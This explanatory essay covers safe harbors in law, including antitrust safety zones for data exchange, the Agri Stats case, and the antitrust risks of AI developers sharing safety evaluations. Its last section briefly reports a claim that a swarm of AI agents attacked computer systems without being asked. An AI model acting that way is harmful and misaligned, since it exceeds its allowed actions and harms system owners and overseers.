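# Designing and retiring safe harbors in AI safety regulation

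## What a safe harbor is and how it changes behavior

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from some or all legal liability if they meet stated conditions. Lawmakers usually attach one to a vaguer duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care, so that people can find out in advance what will satisfy it. One example is E-Verify, a US federal service that more than a million employers use each year to check new employees against a government database. According to *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (Texas Law, 2025), an employer who ran the check faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to have no right to work.

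Statutes seldom use the phrase "safe harbor." Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found it in only a handful of section titles in the US Code, the collected federal statutes, but hundreds of times in the accompanying annotations. Judges and agency officials often supply the name, and they give it to protections of very different strength. Anyone relying on a safe harbor therefore has to check who must honor it and who has to prove what.

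The case for safe harbors in AI regulation rests on activities that can make the public safer but expose those who do them to legal trouble. The three most important are developers sharing safety tests with each other, developers reporting things that went wrong, and outsiders probing models for flaws.

### The AI activities and their legal risks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as helping someone break into a computer network. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, could spot a danger sooner if they shared their results. But they are competitors, and antitrust law forbids some exchanges of information between them. Peter Carstensen and Annkathrin Marschall argued on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2024 that courts should presume such exchanges illegal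 when the information is confidential and competitively sensitive, because rivals who have it can often limit competition without an agreement. Some evaluation results plausibly fit that description, since a rival could learn from them how good an unreleased product is.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator that a model caused or nearly caused harm, or that a safeguard failed. Other developers' systems may have the same fault, and they can fix it once they know. But the report can amount to a written admission by the company that files it. A regulator may open a case because of it, and injured people may try to use it in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers can therefore have good reason to advise against reporting when the law doesn't require it.

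Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. Outside researchers who do this often have to request outputs that a developer's usage policy forbids, which can put them in breach of contract and, depending on the method, at risk under computer-crime law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) described developers that professed support for independent research in their documents but left unclear which tests their policies allowed, so a researcher who guessed wrong would likely lose their account. Individual academics usually face these risks without a legal department to help them.

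### Legal forms

Lawyers use "safe harbor" for at least six kinds of protection. The table gives the usual legal position for each, though the wording of a particular statute can change it.

| Form | What the protected person gets | Whom it binds | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No liability for the covered conduct | The agencies, courts and private plaintiffs that the statute covers | Usually the person claiming it, who must show that the conduct falls within its terms |
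| Affirmative defense | An answer to a claim that someone has already brought | The court hearing the claim, and so the plaintiff | The defendant, who must raise the defense and prove each condition |
| Presumption of compliance | Treatment as having met a duty | The court or agency applying the duty | The person shows the facts that trigger the presumption; the other side must then prove a breach |
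| Use restriction | Reported information stays out of a case against the reporter | The agencies, and sometimes the courts, that the statute covers | The reporter objects to the evidence; statutes differ on who must trace its origin |
| Reduced penalty | A smaller penalty, with the violation left standing | The agency or court that sets the penalty | The violator, who must show that it met the conditions |
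| Non-binding enforcement promise | An agency's statement that it will not normally bring a case | No court and no private plaintiff; the agency can usually change its mind | Nobody in court; the person has to persuade agency staff |

Suppose a developer reports a leak of its customers' medical questions. A state attorney general wants to fine it, and the customers want damages. If the developer has immunity from both, it can ask the judge to end the cases at the start, often before the two sides exchange documents. With an affirmative defense, it may have to open its files, pay experts and perhaps go to trial to prove that it reported "promptly" or took "reasonable" precautions. Even if it wins, it may have spent three years and several million dollars. With a presumption of compliance, the attorney general and the customers must instead prove that the developer fell short. This matters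 most when evidence is scarce, as it often is when the developer holds all the technical records.

A use restriction works differently from all of these because the developer remains fully liable. The attorney general cannot use the report as evidence but can prove the same leak with server logs or a former employee's testimony. How much the restriction protects the developer therefore depends on how much other evidence exists. It comes close to immunity for a fault that nobody outside the company could detect, but offers very little protection after a public accident.

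Reduced penalties are common where regulators want companies to police themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, takes up this model, in which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. But a lower government fine does not affect the customers' claim to damages.

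The weakest form is an agency's statement of how it intends to use its discretion, such as the "safety zones" that the American antitrust agencies once published for information exchanges. Such a statement does not stop private plaintiffs from suing over the same conduct. Similarly, a developer may promise in its terms of service not to sue researchers who test in good faith. That promise may bind the developer as a contract, but it does not bind prosecutors. Unless lawmakers have prevented it, a customer, insurer or cloud provider can usually still stop doing business with a company that has reported a fault, to the extent its contract allows, under any form of safe harbor.

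### Rules, standards and the pull of the edge

Legal commands can be rules or standards. "Encrypt the files that contain the model" is a rule, while "take reasonable care to prevent theft of the model" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore generally take more work to write, because someone has to study the problem in advance. Once written, standards take more work to follow and apply, since each person must guess how a court will see things and each court must then work it out.

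A rule is most worthwhile when many people often face the same question, because it is drafted once and saves effort each time the question comes up. For a rare and unusual event, the advance study may be wasted. Kaplow also argued that when a rule's requirements are easier to find out, people are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is set later. However, a rule fits less closely, catching some harmless conduct and missing some harmful conduct. Rules and standards differ in when their content is set, and either can be simple or detailed. A rule can be a single number, for example, while a standard can have fifteen factors.

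A safe harbor combines a standard with a rule. The standard still applies to everyone, and the rule specifies some conduct that is certain to satisfy it. If a statute requires reasonable care against theft, an agency might add that a developer who encrypts the files and passes a yearly outside inspection has taken reasonable care. A developer who does something else hasn't broken the law by doing so, but it has to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

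Officials can also change the mix of standards, safe harbors and fixed rules over time. Congress once imposed harsh tax treatment on companies that moved their legal home abroad, but spared those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. Regulators first interpreted "substantial" through a list of factors, along with a safe harbor and worked examples. They later removed the safe harbor and examples but kept the factors, and finally replaced the factors with a fixed rule. Officials who retire a safe harbor can therefore leave people with either the standard alone or a fixed rule.

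Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, practiced tax law for eight years and saw clients try hard to qualify for safe harbors when nothing required them to. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) compared safe harbors with their opposite, which she called sure shipwrecks. A sure shipwreck is a rule under which certain conduct definitely breaks the law and all other conduct remains subject to the standard. According to the blog note *convergence versus bunching* (2015), her point was that the two kinds of rule give people different incentives.

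A safe harbor draws conduct towards its limit, and can do so from both sides. For example, a law might forbid lobbyists to offer officials "excessive" hospitality, while the government promises not to question food and drink worth up to $10. A lobbyist who would have spent $15 cuts back to $10 to avoid doubt, while one who would have spent $4 now knows that $10 is safe and spends more. According to Texas Law's account, Morse predicts that lobbyists will tend to spend exactly $10. If the government instead set a sure shipwreck at $100, lobbyists would stay below $100, but one who spent $99 would have no assurance of complying, and the $4 lobbyist would have no new reason to spend more.

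Texas ran something close to a test of this on its schools. In 2004 the state education agency told districts that it would not flag their special education placement policies for audit if pupils in special education made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. Over the next decade, according to Texas Law, the statewide share fell by about a quarter, from 11.7% to 8.6%. Other causes may have contributed, but the decline stopped almost exactly at the audit threshold, which is hard to attribute to chance. The policy didn't require any district to go below 8.5%, but administrators wanted to avoid audits, and children who had no part in the decision went without special education. The agency rescinded the policy in 2017, after a federal reprimand.

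*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse 2025) returned to those children and to others in their position. It argued that a safe harbor does not determine whether conduct outside its boundary is legal, but that people come to treat such conduct as illegal. The danger is greatest when an intermediary applies the safe harbor to someone else. An employer using E-Verify, for example, may turn away any applicant whom the database does not confirm, including one whose name a clerk misspelled, because examining other documents takes time and training. Under a safe harbor for sex equality in college sports, which was based on the proportions of male and female athletes, some colleges met the target by cutting men's wrestling and gymnastics while sparing football, which had powerful supporters.

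AI developers would be intermediaries of the same kind. If a developer promises to leave registered researchers alone, its security staff may start treating every unregistered tester as an attacker, though nothing in the promise requires it. And if an agency protects developers who test for four named dangers, it should expect many of them to test for only those four. Lawmakers do best to set a safe harbor's requirements at a level they would be content to see everyone meet but not exceed.

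### A company deciding whether to report a fault

Whether a safe harbor moves anyone at all depends on what the alternative costs. Imagine a company that discovers a fault in its model which puts it in breach of a legal duty. If it reports the fault without protection, it expects to pay a penalty D. The safe harbor removes a share s of that penalty, and meeting the conditions costs c. If the company keeps quiet, there is a chance p that someone discovers the fault anyway, and the company then pays L. A company that cares only about expected cost reports if

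(1 − s)D + c < pL.

Let D be $40 million, c $1 million, p 0.2 and L $50 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $10 million. Reporting with no safe harbor costs $40 million, so the company keeps quiet. Reporting costs less than silence only if the penalty that remains after protection is below $9 million, so s must exceed 0.775. If a safe harbor removed three quarters of the penalty, the company would still keep quiet, because reporting would cost it $11 million.

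The legal forms matter because s is a share of everything the company stands to lose. If $25 million of the $40 million is a government fine and $15 million is damages to private plaintiffs, complete immunity from the fine gives an s of only 0.625, and the company stays silent. The conditions matter too, because even total immunity would not be enough if qualifying cost $10 million. Governments can also get the report by making silence riskier. If inspections and protected whistleblowers raised p to 0.4, the required s would fall to 0.525.

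Now suppose that s is 0.9 but there is a probability q that the protection will be gone when the company needs it, for example because a court strikes it down or the agency changes its policy before the case closes. The company then expects to pay $4 million with probability 1 − q and $40 million with probability q, plus the $1 million for qualifying. The expected total is 5 + 36q in millions of dollars, which is below 10 only while q is below about 0.14, so a one-in-seven chance of losing the protection is enough to stop the company from reporting.

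A generous safe harbor also weakens the incentive to prevent faults. In the same example, a fault costs the company $10 million on average without the safe harbor and $5 million with a dependable one at s = 0.9, so the company has half as much financial reason to prevent it. This trade-off may be worthwhile if regulators learn something from the reports that they can use to protect people elsewhere, but it isn't if the reports go unused.

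The model's largest omission is harm to the public. A fault might threaten strangers with a billion dollars of injury, but this would not change the company's calculation unless it raised p or L. This is a reason to make some reports compulsory, whatever protection comes with them. The model also leaves out reputation and competition. Customers may leave a company that admits a fault, or may punish it far more for hiding one. A company that reports alone gives its rivals a sales argument, though this disadvantage shrinks when all of them report. Finally, companies can only roughly estimate p and q, and a cautious board may refuse a gamble that is favorable on average.

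### Gaming, staleness and disruptive withdrawal

Gaming is meeting the wording of a safe harbor while defeating its purpose. It goes further than moving to the edge, because the lobbyist who spends exactly $10 is still doing what the government meant to allow. American bankruptcy law generally stops creditors from seizing a failed company's property, but it exempts the parties to certain financial contracts, such as swaps and forwards. An article summarized by the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2025) describes lawyers who now label what are essentially ordinary secured loans as swaps or forwards. One leading firm recommends such labels for many ordinary contracts, even commodity deals that end in physical delivery. A lender who takes that advice seeks a protection that lawmakers meant for somebody else. If a safe harbor for AI developers required only "an outside evaluation", a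 developer could do much the same by hiring a friendly evaluator and picking an easy test.

A safe harbor becomes stale when its conditions no longer track the risk, which can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. An agency might list tests that separate dangerous models from harmless ones when it writes the list. Later models may do dangerous things that none of the tests measures, and their developers would still qualify. Developers may also find better methods that aren't on the list and lose protection by using them. The timing that Kaplow described is a weakness of rules here, because a judge applying a standard can consider what people knew at the time of the conduct, while a rule stays the same until someone revises it.

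Withdrawal happens when an agency, a legislature or a court ends a safe harbor, or when the safe harbor reaches its sunset, the date on which it lapses unless the legislature renews it. Withdrawal is often the right remedy for the other two failures, but it is disruptive when people who relied on the protection lose it for things they have already done, or when they give up useful conduct because nothing has replaced it. In the reporting example, a company that puts q at one in five expects to pay $12.2 million if it reports, so it keeps quiet. Lawmakers can reduce q by grandfathering, which means continuing to protect conduct that took place while the safe harbor was in force. A company can then rely on the law as it stands on the day it reports. Without that assurance, companies may stop reporting well before the protection ends if a sunset is approaching and no renewal is in sight.

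## The antitrust safety zone for exchanging information

From 1993 to 2023, the two US federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told competitors how they could exchange figures on prices and wages without the agencies suing them. The agencies called the protected conduct a safety zone, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue over it. The agencies wrote the safety zone for hospitals, but companies in many other industries came to rely on it. The agencies then withdrew it without replacing it.

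### How sharing data can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as a deal between rivals to fix a price, are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff has to prove only that the deal existed. The rivals cannot defend it by arguing that the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They study the market, ask whether the agreement harmed competition and weigh any harm against the business benefits. That inquiry is expensive, slow and hard to predict, as the International Center for Law & Economics argued in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*.

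Antitrust law treats a deal between rivals to swap data as an agreement even if nobody promises anything about prices, and courts usually judge it under the rule of reason. In the 1996 version of their health care antitrust policy, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that an exchange leading to an agreement on prices or wages would be illegal per se, and that they would generally weigh the harms and benefits of other exchanges. They considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive.

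Sharing data can do harm even when companies make no deal on prices, because it lets each company watch its rivals' decisions. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing in a case about meat companies, calls this "market observability." Suppose a seller makes $1 on each of 100 chickens a week. If it cuts its price by 10 cents, it sells 130 a week and earns $17 a week more than before, until its rivals match the cut. It then goes back to selling 100 and earns $10 a week less than it did originally. If the rivals take three months to notice the cut, the seller is $91 ahead after half a year. If they notice within a week, it is $233 behind, so it has no reason to cut the price.

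Shared price data can help cartel members catch anyone who undercuts the others, and it gives sellers an advantage over buyers who cannot see it. But some exchanges are useful. A hospital that knows what nurses earn elsewhere can offer enough to attract them, and an insurer that has seen a price survey can bargain better. The antitrust agencies wanted to permit exchanges like these without making collusion easier.

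### The five conditions

The first version came out in September 1993, when the Clinton administration was trying to bring down health care costs. Anne Bingaman, who ran the antitrust division, said many providers had put off cost-cutting arrangements because they were unsure of the law (Department of Justice, *Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry*, 1993). Under the 1996 text, the agencies would not challenge a written survey of prices or pay, "absent extraordinary circumstances," if it met five conditions. The agencies said all five were meant to keep competitors from using the survey to discuss or coordinate what they charged or paid.

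The safety zone required a third party, such as a consultant, a university or a trade association, to manage the survey. With a third party in charge, competitors don't need to meet and don't see each other's raw answers. But a third party can also make an exchange more dangerous, because companies have reason to distort what they tell their rivals and a trusted auditor stops them. The Department of Justice now treats the reliability of the data as one of the features that make an exchange risky.

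The data had to be more than three months old. In the chicken example, this gives the price-cutter three months before its rivals find out. The delay achieves much less where prices seldom change. If hospitals set nurses' pay once a year, a figure from four months ago may well still be current. A monthly survey also gives its participants a continuous series that is always three months behind, which software can use to estimate current figures. Doha Mekki, then a senior official at the Department of Justice, similarly warned in February 2023 that fast algorithms could work out competitors' strategies from large quantities of aggregated data, according to *Out with the Old* by Sokler, Miller and Thornton.

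At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic. If only two hospitals contribute equally to an average of $52, the one that charges $50 can work out that the other charges $54. With five, each hospital can work out only the average of the other four, but in a town with five hospitals, those four are all of its competitors. A larger number doesn't guarantee safety either. Mekki pointed to an unlawful exchange that had as many as 365 participants.

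No provider could account for more than 25% of a statistic by weight. Without this cap, a hospital that treated 80% of the patients would largely determine the average, and everyone could infer its prices from that average. Yet four big hospitals with 24.75% each and a small clinic with 1% satisfy both the cap and the minimum of five providers. Each big hospital can then subtract its own figures to get what is effectively an average of its three big rivals.

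Finally, the survey had to combine the data so that recipients could not identify what any one provider charged or paid. This condition is a standard, and it catches some evasions that satisfy the numerical conditions. Whether a survey meets it depends on what else the recipients know. Suppose a report on last spring's prices gives an average of $100 for five hospitals, and a second report on the same months adds a sixth hospital and gives $102. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth charged $112, although neither report reveals it alone. Mekki cited *Todd v. Exxon*, a 2001 appeals court decision, on companies that were able to disaggregate combined data.

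The conditions mostly protect contributors' identities, but an average can weaken competition even when nobody can tell whose prices went into it. A seller that charges $94 and learns that the average is $100 can raise its price with little fear of losing customers, even if it doesn't know who the other sellers are.

### From hospitals to other industries

The 1996 text did not extend the zone beyond health care, but the agencies did so over the following twenty years. According to The National Law Review's *The Other Shoe Drops* (2023), they echoed its criteria in their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2014 the FTC described the zone on its website as guidance for data exchanges in general, and in 2016 the two agencies included it in their guidance for human resources professionals. In the experience of Sokler and colleagues, who are antitrust lawyers, trade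 associations and consultants in many industries relied heavily on the zone.

When the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the health care statements in July 2023, it complained that companies had used the zone in "contexts and industries that were never contemplated by the agencies." It gave the example of employers sharing sensitive wage and benefit information with each other. It did not say how many cases there were, and cited Mekki's speech as its source.

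The complaint is only partly fair. The agencies probably didn't have meatpackers in mind when they issued the 1993 statements, but the statements expressly covered surveys of hospital wages, and the 2016 guidance publicized the zone to personnel departments everywhere. Employers who followed it were doing what the agencies had invited them to do. The agencies also had no good way to see how widely the zone was being used, because its conditions did not require anyone to register a survey or report that they were relying on the protection.

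### Two cases from the meat industry

In July 2022 the Department of Justice sued three poultry companies, Cargill, Wayne Farms and Sanderson Farms, along with the consulting firm WMS and the consultant G. Jonathan Meng. According to the department's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2023), the companies and others had exchanged pay data for poultry plant workers since 2000 or earlier. The surveys gave current and future pay for particular jobs at identifiable plants. The consultants also supervised yearly meetings, the last in 2019, where the companies shared such information in person. The companies contacted each other directly for advice on pay as well. The exchange had a third-party manager but met almost none of the safety zone's other aims.

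The defendants settled when the department sued. The companies agreed to pay restitution to workers and accept a monitor for ten years, and the consultants agreed to stop running surveys that involve confidential, competitively sensitive information. The consultants consented to the Department of Justice's *Final Judgment* (2023), which the department filed that June, so there was no trial of the claims against them. The judgments last ten years from the day the court enters them, but the government can end them after five. During the comment period in late 2022, the retired law professor Peter Carstensen asked the agencies to revise their guidance and emphasize that such information exchanges are likely to be unlawful. The department withdrew the health care statements a few months later but did not write the guidance he had requested.

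The second case concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana company that took data on prices, output and costs directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. It audited the data and sent it back in reports that usually named the participants. The weekly reports used figures 6 to 13 days old. For a product such as boneless chicken breast of a certain weight and packaging, a processor could see how its price ranked, how it compared with the national average and the top quarter, and how much more it would earn by charging either of those prices. Some product categories had only two participants. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocers and restaurants.

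The department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined. Agri Stats replied that the government had no empirical evidence of market-wide price rises or cuts in output, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). It also compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, which can help companies reduce their costs. In February 2026 a judge refused to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain," according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties settled in May, just as the trial was due to begin. It would have been the first trial in decades in a federal enforcement case centered on information exchange.

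The court therefore never tested the government's evidence at trial. Marc Rysman, the plaintiffs' economist, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that Agri Stats showed as low as they were to cut prices that it showed as high. In a competitive market, the two rates should be roughly equal. He also compared prices before and after Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits. Allowing for other influences, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. These are estimates by one side's expert, and the pork and turkey figures are upper values, but the pattern is consistent across several products.

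The table compares the conditions of the old safety zone with the terms in the Department of Justice's account of the settlement.

| Matter | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Price data | Allowed if the survey met the conditions | No sales reports or non-public prices from Agri Stats; a subsidiary may continue its less detailed price reports |
| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average; 90 days for data that reflects production decisions |
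| Contributors to a statistic | At least five | At least three, where the statistic covers half or more of sales of that meat |
| Largest contributor | 25% | 70%, for the same statistics |
| Access for buyers | No requirement | Most reports on sale to any interested buyer on reasonable terms |
| Supervision | None | A monitor for up to seven years |

For costs and output, the settlement's numerical limits are looser than those of the safety zone the agencies had abandoned as too permissive. The government relied instead on the ban on price reports and on access for buyers, which the old zone never required. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" for a company that, in its view, had raised food prices for two decades.

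The settlement needs the court's approval after a 60-day public comment period that opened on June 5, 2026, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). Under a court order of May 18, Agri Stats must follow the terms while the court considers them. Agri Stats also reached non-monetary settlements in private cases over turkey and chicken in March and a further settlement over pork in May, according to DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026). The meat producers face private claims too. In November 2026, a federal judge in Illinois approved about $90 million in settlements between six producers and turkey buyers, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

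Neither case shows harm from a survey that met all five conditions. The poultry companies shared future pay plans, and Agri Stats compared prices only a week or two old, in reports that named the participants and sometimes covered only two of them. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* also concludes that Agri Stats probably operated outside the zone. The cases are good evidence that exchanging data can hurt workers and shoppers, but much weaker evidence that the zone's conditions had failed.

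### Withdrawal without a replacement

The Department of Justice withdrew the statements on February 3, 2023, the day after Mekki's speech, and the FTC followed on July 14. Both considered them outdated and too permissive about information sharing. Mekki said harmful conduct could meet many or even all of the zone's conditions, and that companies had misread the zone or applied it in the wrong industries. Both agencies said they would proceed case by case, and that recent enforcement actions would give companies enough guidance.

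In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew the general collaboration guidelines of 2000, which had their own safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The American Action Forum quotes the agencies as saying that the guidelines did not address AI or algorithmic pricing and relied on "outdated and withdrawn policy statements," so the first withdrawal was part of the reason for the second. The agencies also objected that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes.

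That last objection is weak. The International Center for Law & Economics answers that a safety zone only sets out which cases deserve the agencies' time, which the antitrust laws neither require nor prohibit. The argument that the safety zone is out of date is much stronger, since a three-month delay protects less when software can make use of old data. But that is a reason to change the delay, and it doesn't explain why companies should have no guidance. The National Law Review's article accepted that the statements were due for a close review after thirty years, but criticized the agencies for ending them without proposing replacements. Sokler and colleagues objected that the department had not acknowledged that many exchanges, perhaps most, are harmless or useful. When the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented and warned that businesses would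 be left "grasping in the dark."

Withdrawing the zone did not make any survey illegal, because the zone had never changed the law. Lawyers told clients to review their exchanges and suggested that the old conditions were still a sensible starting point. A company that took this advice might have continued much as before, but with less confidence and higher legal fees. The FTC's notice did not preserve protection for surveys that companies had run on the zone's terms, and the 2024 withdrawal had no transition period.

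It is much less clear how companies responded. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main damage is to collaborations that companies narrow, delay or abandon, which is plausible but hard to observe. The lawyers' articles offer predictions and professional experience, but do not count surveys before and after 2023. Rysman's price estimates measure what happened when Agri Stats stopped reporting under pressure from private lawsuits, so they don't show how companies responded to the zone's withdrawal. Since the agencies never asked users of the zone to identify themselves, a researcher would have to use trade associations' records to work out who ran surveys and who stopped. A registration requirement would have made the misuse and the effects of withdrawal easier to measure.

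### Proposals for new guidance

On February 23, 2026, under new leadership, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and took comments until April 24. They asked which topics and technologies the guidance should cover, such as algorithmic pricing and data sharing. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that his predecessors had acted "out of spite and resentment" in the 2024 decision and left millions of businesses without guidance.

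The International Center for Law & Economics proposes a return to market-share limits. It wants to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% zone for joint research, following a European model. Participants whose success took them over the limit would keep their protection for two more years. The reasoning is that companies with a small combined share cannot raise prices for long, because their customers will go elsewhere. Such a limit would exclude an exchange like Agri Stats, which covered the vast majority of American meat processors, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats*, 2026). It would also exclude a wage survey of every hospital in a city, the kind the 1993 zone was for. It would probably be of little use to the leading AI developers, who want clearer rules for their joint safety work.

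The Center therefore proposes a separate zone for data sharing that would apply at any market share. An independent third party would run the exchange, and the data would have to be aggregated or anonymized. Participants could not include current prices, output or business plans, and others in the market could get access on equal terms. Open access would address a weakness of the 1996 conditions, which did nothing for buyers. But "aggregated or anonymized" is looser than the old requirement. In an industry with six companies, if a table lists individual figures without names, readers might soon work out whose they are.

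The American Action Forum would keep closer to the old design and adjust its numbers. It suggests a delay that depends on how often the data changes, which would help with wages that employers set once a year. It would also set a minimum number of contributors, a maximum share for each, or both. It wants the agencies to clarify what a third party may do with the raw data for its own business.

Practitioners disagree about how exact the new conditions should be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) collects answers from a panel of antitrust experts that includes former senior enforcers. One wanted bright lines to cite to clients, and another asked for an updated version of the 1996 statement on price and cost surveys. A third thought today's collaborations might be too complex for fixed numbers of competitors or months, and would settle for standards that help companies see when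 they risk liability. The agencies were still revising the guidelines when the Chamber published these answers in July 2026.

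## Sharing safety evaluations between competing AI developers

Leading AI developers have a stake in that revision because they compete for customers but want to cooperate on safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government to permit certain safety conversations between rival developers. Within a week, four subscribers had sued Anthropic and three competitors, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. The legal risk depends on whether developers share test results, adopt common safety standards or agree to delay their models, though the debate since then has often treated all cooperation on safety as a single activity.

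### Sharing results, setting standards and slowing down

Suppose two developers both test whether their models can help someone make a dangerous virus. If they swap test questions and results, each can still decide for itself what to release and when. Courts would probably judge the exchange under the rule of reason, and the developers could point to benefits that antitrust law recognizes, such as better products and less duplicated research. The main danger is that the results reveal commercial plans.

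A common standard limits each developer's freedom. Two developers might agree, for example, not to release a model that fails a virus test without adding safeguards. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards as well, which are common. But companies can also use a safety standard to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. Steel companies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a national electrical code, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The safety argument was convenient because some scientists did worry about toxic fumes from burning plastic. AI developers could similarly shut out rivals by requiring a test that only the largest developers could afford.

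An agreement to slow development carries the most antitrust risk, because companies compete on how fast their products improve as well as on price. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers, which had presented the arrangement as cooperative research, settled that year without admitting liability. AI developers would argue that their case is different because slower progress on AI makes the public safer, whereas delaying pollution controls was plainly bad for the public.

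*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle to that argument. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that this was no defense. Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so courts applying the rule of reason could consider only how a restraint affected competition, not whether competition was good.

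Developers who share a virus test can defend themselves without claiming that competition is dangerous. Developers who set a standard often can too, for example by arguing that customers cannot judge a model's safety themselves and need a common measure to compare products. But the usual reason for agreeing to slow down is that racing is dangerous, which is very close to what the engineers argued in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Under that decision, developers could lose even if they were right about the danger. They would have a better chance of defending a short testing period within a wider standard than a cap on how fast models may improve, though no court has yet decided either question for AI.

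### What developers already share

Developers were sharing safety information before the dispute began. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attacks on those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members can share this information without disclosing prices or release dates, although a warning about an unreleased model's capabilities may come close to revealing a product plan.

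OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more errors. The exercise carried little antitrust risk because the models were already on sale and everyone could read the results. But testing models already on sale also meant that any warning came after the public had started using them.

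More recent cooperation has been less public. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had at one point earlier that year secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security risks.

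The question became much more prominent on September 12, when Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which made progress much faster, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, and that every leading developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

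He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic would do this regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, to let companies coordinate, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover the limits on pace that he hoped they would produce.

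Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

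Sacks was right about the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so any developer may slow down by itself. Anthropic later did so, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This gives a cautious company good reason to want an agreement, but it also gives antitrust officials good reason to be wary of one, because customers benefit when companies are afraid of falling behind.

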